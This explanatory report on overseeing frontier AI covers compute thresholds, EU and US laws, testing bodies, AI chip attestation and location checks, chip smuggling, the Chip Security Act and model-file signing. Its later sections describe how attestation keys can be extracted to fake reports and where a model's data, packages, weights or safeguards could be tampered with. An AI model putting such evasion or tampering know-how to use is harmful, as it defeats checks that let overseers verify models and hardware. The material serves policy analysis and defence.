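# Overseeing frontier AI models: supply chain trust, licensing, audit and regulator capacity

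## Frontier models, the authorities over them and the tools they have

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Customers use them to write software, analyze documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Governments worry most about large cyberattacks, models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and developers losing control of a model.

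Public supervision of these models is only a few years old. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed narrower statutes in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It finds that they roughly agree that developers should write and publish a safety framework and assess and reduce risks, but differ on which companies, models and harms to cover.

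### From training run to product

A developer starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. The resulting values are the model's weights. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen behavior that earned a high score. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all of this as one model, from the start of the large pre-training run through release and use.

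Most developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that sells access can monitor users, change the model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

Developers' own staff use models before release, and sometimes instead of releasing them, often to build the next model. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. In Europe, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases.

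Cars are easier for regulators to test than AI models. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results, a practice that Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts with AI testing. The crash laboratory has the whole car, but an outside tester of a chatbot has only the version the developer serves, with the developer's filters and limits on computing time per answer. Those limits matter because the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. An outside test that finds nothing dangerous may therefore have been too weak. Other evidence isn't in the product at all, such as test results with the safeguards off, odd behavior during training, or the list of employees who can copy the weights.

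### Who controls which layer

A frontier model's supply chain consists of the chips, firmware, data centers, software, data and outside models that the developer uses to build and run it. Different actors control different parts of the chain.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | The processor's circuits and built-in security features | Nvidia for much of the market; Google and Amazon design their own |
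| Chip manufacture | The physical chip, with its memory and packaging | Chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on Dutch lithography machines and mostly Korean memory |
| Firmware | The low-level code that starts and manages the chip | The chip designer, and server makers for the surrounding boards |
| Data center | Buildings, power, networks, physical access | Cloud companies, specialist operators, and some developers |
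| Software | Drivers, training frameworks, code libraries | Nvidia for its own drivers and tools; open-source maintainers for much of the rest |
| Data | Text, code, images, human ratings, machine-generated examples | Publishers, website owners and contractors supply it; the developer selects it |
| Weights | The trained model itself | The developer, until it publishes them or a thief copies them |
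| Access service | The app or API, with accounts, filters and logs | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model |

No government has authority over all of these, and laws on frontier models mostly target one actor. CSIS reports that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have bound compute providers and auditors. Governments influence the hardware layers mainly through export controls and purchasing rules. Export law can also apply to the models themselves. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued a directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

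According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the model's legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers needed some way to say which models they meant, ideally one that a developer could apply before training starts. They settled on compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. (The thresholds count a total, not a speed, though policy papers often gloss the unit as operations "per second".)

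The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to calling it a frontier model, and imposes heavier duties. SB 53 and several other US texts set their threshold at 10^26.

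For most large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should be the number of active parameters.

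Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 operations

The run's total compute is more than double the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the American one. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilization. By its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization), this run would take 10,000 chips about 56 days.

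The developer knows both P and D when it plans the run, so under EU law it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, which gives a range of 1.7×10^25 to 3.1×10^25 operations, and the model's classification is the same at both ends. The model falls outside California's SB 53. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count towards that act's total, but the developer would have to use a further 7.6×10^25 operations on them, over three times the original run, to reach the act's threshold.

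### What the number leaves out

Training compute is a stand-in for capability. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, no research shows that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26. Their main evidence is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. It outdid other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and its results improved with the computing power spent on each answer, which training totals don't include. Size was also a poor guide, since the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding within months and probably fell short of 10^26. Both models are now old, but developers across the industry have copied o1's method, which makes the objection stronger.

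It is also unclear what compute to count when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or if a future model keeps learning after release. The Commission's guidelines settle part of this. A developer must include the compute used for privately generated training data, even for samples it threw away, but can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a large "parent" model whose abilities it distills into a smaller one. Excluding the parent model looks like a gap, because the small model can inherit much of the parent's skill while its own count stays low. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that US states may answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

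A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to moving the threshold. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can make that change without new legislation. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks frontier-level capabilities, though under the guidelines it cannot rely on good safeguards to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable or influential enough.

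US legislators added a second test, measured in dollars. An amendment to SB 1047 limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train, so that it wouldn't cover ordinary models as compute prices fell. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some basic duties, but only one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework and summarize its risk assessments. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

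Outsiders can often check a company's revenue, but revenue reveals little about danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a frontier model and still count as small. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law mainly on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. That would cover such a laboratory, but not a small firm that builds something dangerous cheaply. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

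### Instruments, from light to heavy

Once the law defines whom it covers, a government can choose among the tools in the table, which are listed from least to most intrusive for the business.

| Instrument | Timing | What it demands of a regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure: the developer publishes its safety framework and summaries of its tests | At or before release, then with each update | Staff who can read the documents critically, and a power to punish false statements |
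| Incident reporting: the developer tells an authority when something goes seriously wrong | Mostly after release, sometimes during testing or internal use | A workable definition of an incident, a secure channel, and people who can act on a report quickly |
| Audit: an outsider checks the developer's claims against a standard, with non-public information | Before or after release | A standard worth auditing against, legal access to the evidence, and a check on the auditors |
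| License: the developer may not train, release or use the model without permission | Before the licensed step | Criteria it can defend, and enough expertise to decide each case without long delay |
| Suspension: the authority orders the developer to restrict or withdraw the model | Mostly after release | Evidence that will stand up in court, and a way to confirm that the model is really offline |

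Political support has declined for the measures near the bottom of the table. Every text in the CSIS comparison includes a published safety framework. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE included mandatory outside evaluation but later dropped it, though Illinois has since adopted it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement.

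Oversight does not divide neatly into "before" and "after" release. A license that applies only to public release does not cover a model that has spent six months inside the company writing code and running experiments. Once a model's weights are published, suspension comes too late, so any protection for the public must come from checks before release.

### Testers and regulators

In the EU, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products built on models. They have been slow to start.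 *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the administration had recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the bills and papers that mention it still use the old name. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of Commerce, runs export controls, deciding which advanced chips can be exported and to whom. Among the states, California gives the main role to its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and the confidential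 summaries on internal use, while the Attorney General enforces the act.

Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and has no regulatory powers.

CAISI and UK AISI are testing bodies that see what a developer agrees to show them. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company and the rest of government, but they can't order anyone to delay a release. The AI Office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and California's Attorney General are regulators and can compel companies to act. One argument for keeping the roles apart is that a company may be franker with a tester that has no power to fine it. But testing then depends on developers' goodwill, and in the US its terms are hard to inspect. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for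 testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The AI Office both tests and regulates, so a developer that opens its model to the Office's evaluators also gives evidence to the body that can fine it.

The US government may yet introduce mandatory requirements. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on October 4, 2026, was considering mandatory incident reporting, as its head, Jay Clayton, said that month. The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by the start of February 2027.

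## Verifying AI chips: identity, tampering and location

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which countries may receive advanced American AI chips, but it has trouble finding out whether the chips stay there. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains why in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Most of the chips that US companies sell abroad come from factories outside the United States, beyond the easy reach of US law enforcement. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can get involved at each sale.

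Remote checks are meant to establish that a chip is genuine, that nobody has altered its firmware, and that it is where its exporter says it is. The location check depends on the other two, because a smuggler who can impersonate a chip can also fake its location.

### How a chip proves its identity

The method relies on digital signatures. A device holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that device, but cannot forge one. On an AI chip the process runs roughly like this:

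1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret into the chip by writing it into tiny links that nobody can reset. The chip derives its private key from this secret, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At power-up, the chip first runs a short program in permanent memory. The program checks the maker's signature on the firmware and refuses to load an altered version. The chip also records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware, a number that changes if anyone changes a single bit of the code.
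3. An outside verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprints against a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

The signed report, called an attestation, proves that a particular genuine chip is currently running approved firmware, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

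An attestation report doesn't prove that the firmware is free of serious bugs, since the maker may have signed flawed code. It also reveals nothing about the chip's circuits, so a designer or factory could hide an extra circuit without changing the fingerprints. The verifier has to trust the maker, which issues the certificates and keeps the list of approved firmware. If the chip is rented, even a perfect report doesn't identify who is renting it.

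Physical attack is the more pressing problem. The main commercial use of attestation is in confidential computing, where it assures customers that their work is running in encrypted memory that the server's owner cannot read. In 2025, academic researchers defeated this check on current Intel and AMD server processors by fitting a cheap device between the processor and its memory. They observed the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys from it, including keys that sign attestation reports. They could then produce valid reports from a machine with its protections off. The attacks require hands-on access to the server, and processor makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks.

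This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can count on guards and locked doors. Under export controls, though, the suspect may own the building where the chips are kept. The researchers did not extract the key fused into an Nvidia AI chip, and the work needed per chip would matter as much as whether extraction is possible. An attack that takes a laboratory a week is of little use to a smuggler with 10,000 chips, but an easy, repeatable one would defeat the scheme.

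### Measuring distance by delay

A chip cannot reliably report its own position by satellite because the signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Delay-based verification, or ping-based verification, instead uses the speed of light to check a chip's location.

A trusted server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and reads off the round-trip time t. The signal covered the distance d twice in that time, so

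d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond (ms). A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. Light in ordinary optical fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed, which brings the distance down to about 1,000 km. Only the larger figure is a strict limit, because a smuggler might use a radio link for part of the route.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light in vacuum | Limit in fiber | How useful that is |
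| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 ms | 30 km | 20 km | Tells one metropolitan area from the next |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Not quite enough in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Enough in Singapore, almost 2,000 km from the nearest Chinese province |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Too loose for anywhere in Southeast Asia |

Network congestion and the time the chip spends signing both increase the round-trip time t. If signing takes 4 of the 10 ms, the chip is at most 900 km from the landmark, but the verifier can subtract those 4 ms only if it knows that the chip cannot sign faster. Using several landmarks narrows the location further, because each reply places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

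These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To pass as being in Malaysia, a chip in Shenzhen would have to answer a Malaysian landmark faster than light could make the round trip. Forwarding the challenge through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the chip in Shenzhen still has to sign the response. A smuggler could instead extract the key and install it on a computer in Malaysia, so the attacks on confidential computing also matter for location verification.

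*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, found software-only location verification feasible and fairly cheap. A later demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips succeeded, using rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Transformer gives no accuracy figure for the demonstration. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor. The demonstration is also weak evidence of how well the system would work with thousands of chips behind many companies' firewalls.

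The cost of location verification looks small. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. IAPS estimates that the update might cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would cost roughly $25,000 each per year. The servers would then cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

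A chip can reply to a location check only if it is on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the method therefore offers little visibility while chips are in shipping or storage. This could leave out many chips, as *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. A missing reply is also ambiguous. The chip may be broken, boxed up, behind a misconfigured firewall or diverted to a city such as Shenzhen, and someone has to go and check which.

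### Inspections and certificates

CSET compared five ways of locating a chip: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, relying on inventory software, and geolocation, which includes delay-based checks. It considers a method effective if it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and IAPS notes that the people under inspection could now generate the footage with AI.

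Feldgoise and his co-authors then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspection did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. That consistency is impressive, but the result still depends on the ranges the modelers chose and on how often they assumed smugglers would defeat each method. The modelers see inspections as a useful supplement, mainly for following up leads. IAPS suggests a similar arrangement, with automatic checks for all chips and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

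Inspectors can detect things that a delay measurement can't, such as a rack full of empty server cases, but they have to arrive unannounced. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill in Congress provides only for "periodic" audits, so an operator who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors come.

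Periodic certification is the lightest option. A company that Commerce considers reliable declares at intervals that it still has all its chips. This might work for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad and has a lot to lose from a false statement. It offers very little protection against a buyer that set out to deceive.

### How many chips reach China

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026). These chips may provide about a third of China's AI computing power, though the share could be more than half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Tavenner cites another estimate that smugglers brought in over 450,000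 chips in 2024 and 2025.

The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to show how much the estimate depends on that guess.

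Court cases reveal only the minimum amount of chip diversion, so they don't support Nvidia's claim that smuggling is a "nonfactor". A company spokesperson made that claim and put the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through unprotected monitoring pages on Chinese internet addresses. Of these, 374 were from the Blackwell generation, which the US bars from sale to China. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the hardware is elsewhere, and that it hadn't established any violation.

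A model's weights can also provide evidence of which type of chip it was trained on. Before training starts, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends on the type of chip. Some of that pattern survives training. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that the American researcher Will Depue found Blackwell patterns in the published weights of six models from four Chinese companies. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he exactly reproduced 445 full rows of starting values on a Blackwell chip but could not on an H100. The method also identified the correct chip type for all 24 models whose developers had declared their hardware. This is strong evidence of which chips the companies used, but it doesn't show where the chips were, and the companies could have rented them abroad.

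The research group C4ADS (2026) traced supply routes that include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company with opaque ownership that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. The amounts it could document on the other routes were much smaller. Tom's Hardware puts the Southeast Asian shipments at $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. In October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered former Megaspeed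 executive Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. According to El Español, Reuters reported that Alice Huang had facilitated at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments to Chinese companies, which no court has established. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and is cooperating with the US authorities. Commerce added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, on November 23, 2026, about a year after the case went to the Justice Department.

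Location checks might have flagged Megaspeed's chips earlier if the chips had left their approved sites, but they would not have affected chips that Commerce itself approved for China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, the most powerful chip of its older Hopper generation, to selected Chinese buyers. Licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026 showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of May 11. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. By May the two chipmakers had not yet delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the number approved is well within Epoch AI's estimated range for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

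Chips can be rented remotely without being shipped. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that might be running regional services for an American company, or might be part of a training cluster for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's location is the same in both cases. Commerce issued an interim rule against such rentals on November 16, 2026, but enforcing it requires knowing who the customer is, which a location ping can't show.

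### Limits built into the chip

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from January 2024, described two designs that go beyond reporting and limit how chips can be used. In the first, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which the operator must renew. A diverted chip would get no renewal and would eventually stop working. The second design limits which chips can connect to each other at high speed. Customers could use small groups of chips, but nobody could combine thousands of diverted ones into a cluster that trains frontier models. RAND suggested that chips with such features might be exempted from export controls, so that companies could sell more of them abroad.

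The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* the same month. The report pointed out that many of the necessary parts, including signed firmware and attestation, already existed in commercial products. Their protection against tampering would have to be much stronger before a government could rely on them against a determined state, and the report proposed a program of research and incentives to strengthen it.

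Since then, companies have mostly built attestation, monitoring software and trial location checks, which report on chips without restricting them. US regulators have made some use of these tools. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a 2025 change requiring foreign data centers to be able to verify that imported chips stayed in the country if they wanted a standing authorization to import them. Delay-based checks were one accepted method. Expiring licenses remain only a proposal, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wants to revive them. He plans a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

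A faulty location check gives an investigator a false lead, whereas a fault in a licensing system stops an honest customer's data center. A thief who stole the key that signs the licenses could also keep diverted chips running indefinitely.

### Backdoors, kill switches and the Chip Security Act

Much of the public argument has been about the second approach, although the bill in Congress concerns the first. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips contain no kill switches, which let an outsider turn a chip off remotely, and no backdoors, which are hidden ways in. It argued that both are bad ideas because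 any such feature is a weakness that hackers or hostile states could also find.

Transformer objects that delay-based checks need neither feature and don't expose the data a chip is processing. Nvidia also worries that if foreign customers come to see American chips as tracking devices, some may switch to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, even though Transformer reported in 2025 that those suppliers were still well behind in quality and volume.

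The industry has sounded different in public and in private about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). This account relies on one politician's memory of conversations with no written record, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet. But Nvidia had by then been selling its own location tool for months.

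In its reply to Nvidia, *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, maintains that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The text that Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defense bill on June 28, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is weaker. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (preventing a chip from working outside a set area), or mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity.

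So the Act would not make the Commerce Secretary demand a kill switch, but it would not prohibit one either. The same list leaves Commerce's other powers under export law untouched, and nothing in the text stops a manufacturer from adding such a feature voluntarily. The words "backdoor" and "spyware" don't appear. Within two years Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could later require them. A court might well read the rules of construction as ruling out a kill switch there too, although the text does not say that Commerce "may not require" one.

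The bill does give foreign customers a more concrete reason for concern, because Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Assurances about kill switches would not address a government's objection to Washington holding a register of its data centers. But customers already depend on the maker's good faith. Whoever controls Nvidia's signing keys could sign a firmware update that disables chips, though the operators would still have to install it.

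### The defense bill

Congress is close to adopting the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026 to include it and two related bills. Her sources said the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defense authorization every year for half a century.

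| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, with US controls to follow if negotiations fail |

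Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. The White House had not endorsed the three bills in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though it had added the provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

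Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce wide discretion. The Secretary could accept on-site audits, certification by a trusted company, delay-based checks or anything else that gives "significant confidence", and could vary the requirement by region and by company. Commerce would have 210 days to report its choice to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finalize them. If the bill became law this month, the checks could begin as late as December 2027. The 2025 version allowed 180 days. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include a reporting requirement.

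The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would be exempt until they next changed hands, and the requirement would still not reach those already in China. Commerce would not have to demand location checks that involve physical changes to hardware, though again the wording does not forbid it from doing so. The definition also leaves out products not designed or marketed for data centers. That seems to exempt gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which the US has restricted since 2023 and of which Lava found 1,156 on Chinese addresses. The Secretary could waive any of the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign competition. Congress would get 30 days' notice.

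### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia acted before Congress did. On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, it announced it would require some overseas specialized AI cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Customers use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

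The software uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to read data from the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports three chip generations but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, the auditor must rely on data from a machine the customer controls. The H100 demonstration suggests that this limitation comes more from the product than from the chip.

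Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about a third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled. The company has not disclosed how many chips it has sold in total, when the requirement starts, exactly how the software determines a chip's location, what happens to a provider that refuses, or whether Commerce will see the data outside an audit. Until Commerce has that access, the Bureau will learn where these chips are only by asking the companies that hold them.

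## Tracing and protecting the software, data and weights of a model

A genuine chip in an approved data center can still train a model on tampered data, and a thief can still copy the finished model. Developers guard against tampering mainly by keeping records, such as file hashes, digital signatures and lists of the software and data used. Records do little to prevent theft, so developers also have to control which people and systems can access the weights.

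### Where somebody could alter a model

Suppose a company trains a chatbot. It gathers text from the web, pays contractors to write example conversations, and installs hundreds of open-source packages (code that volunteers and companies share for free). After months of training, it uploads the weights to a public repository. A second company downloads them, fine-tunes them for customer service and sells the result.

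| Step | What somebody could alter | Who could do it | Record that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Add or change text | Anyone who can edit a web page, or a contractor | A list of sources with dates and a fingerprint of each file |
| Installing packages | Slip in a malicious version | A package's maintainer, or someone with the maintainer's password | A list of exact package versions, with signatures |
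| Training | Change the code, the data mix or the scoring of answers | Employees, intruders, the data center's operator | A log of the code, data and saved copies of the model |
| Storing the weights | Edit or swap the files | Employees with write access, intruders | A fingerprint taken when training ends |
| Publishing | Replace the files or upload a look-alike | The repository, or someone who takes over the developer's account | The developer's signature |
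| Fine-tuning | Change the model's behavior or remove its safeguards | The second company | An ingredient list that names the original model |

A record can reveal only changes made after it was created. If an intruder edits the weights before the developer takes the fingerprint, the fingerprint will match the edited file. An insider who can alter both the model and the log can also hide a change, which is one reason to keep a copy of the log where the developer cannot rewrite it.

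### Signing model files

Signing lets people who download a model check that they have the same files that the developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a common specification for it in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing. OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the security company HiddenLayer, among others. With Sigstore, a free signing service that the specification supports, the process works like this:

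1. Software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the model. It then writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to an identity. The signer proves this identity by logging in to an existing account, such as a company email address. The certificate expires within minutes, so the developer has no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
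4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete old ones unnoticed. Developers can search it for signatures that somebody else made in their name.
5. Whoever downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks both the signature and the identity behind it.

A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the developer splits it into 80 files, the manifest needs 80 lines for the weights, each with a 32-byte hash. Changing even one parameter would change the hash of its file, and the check would fail.

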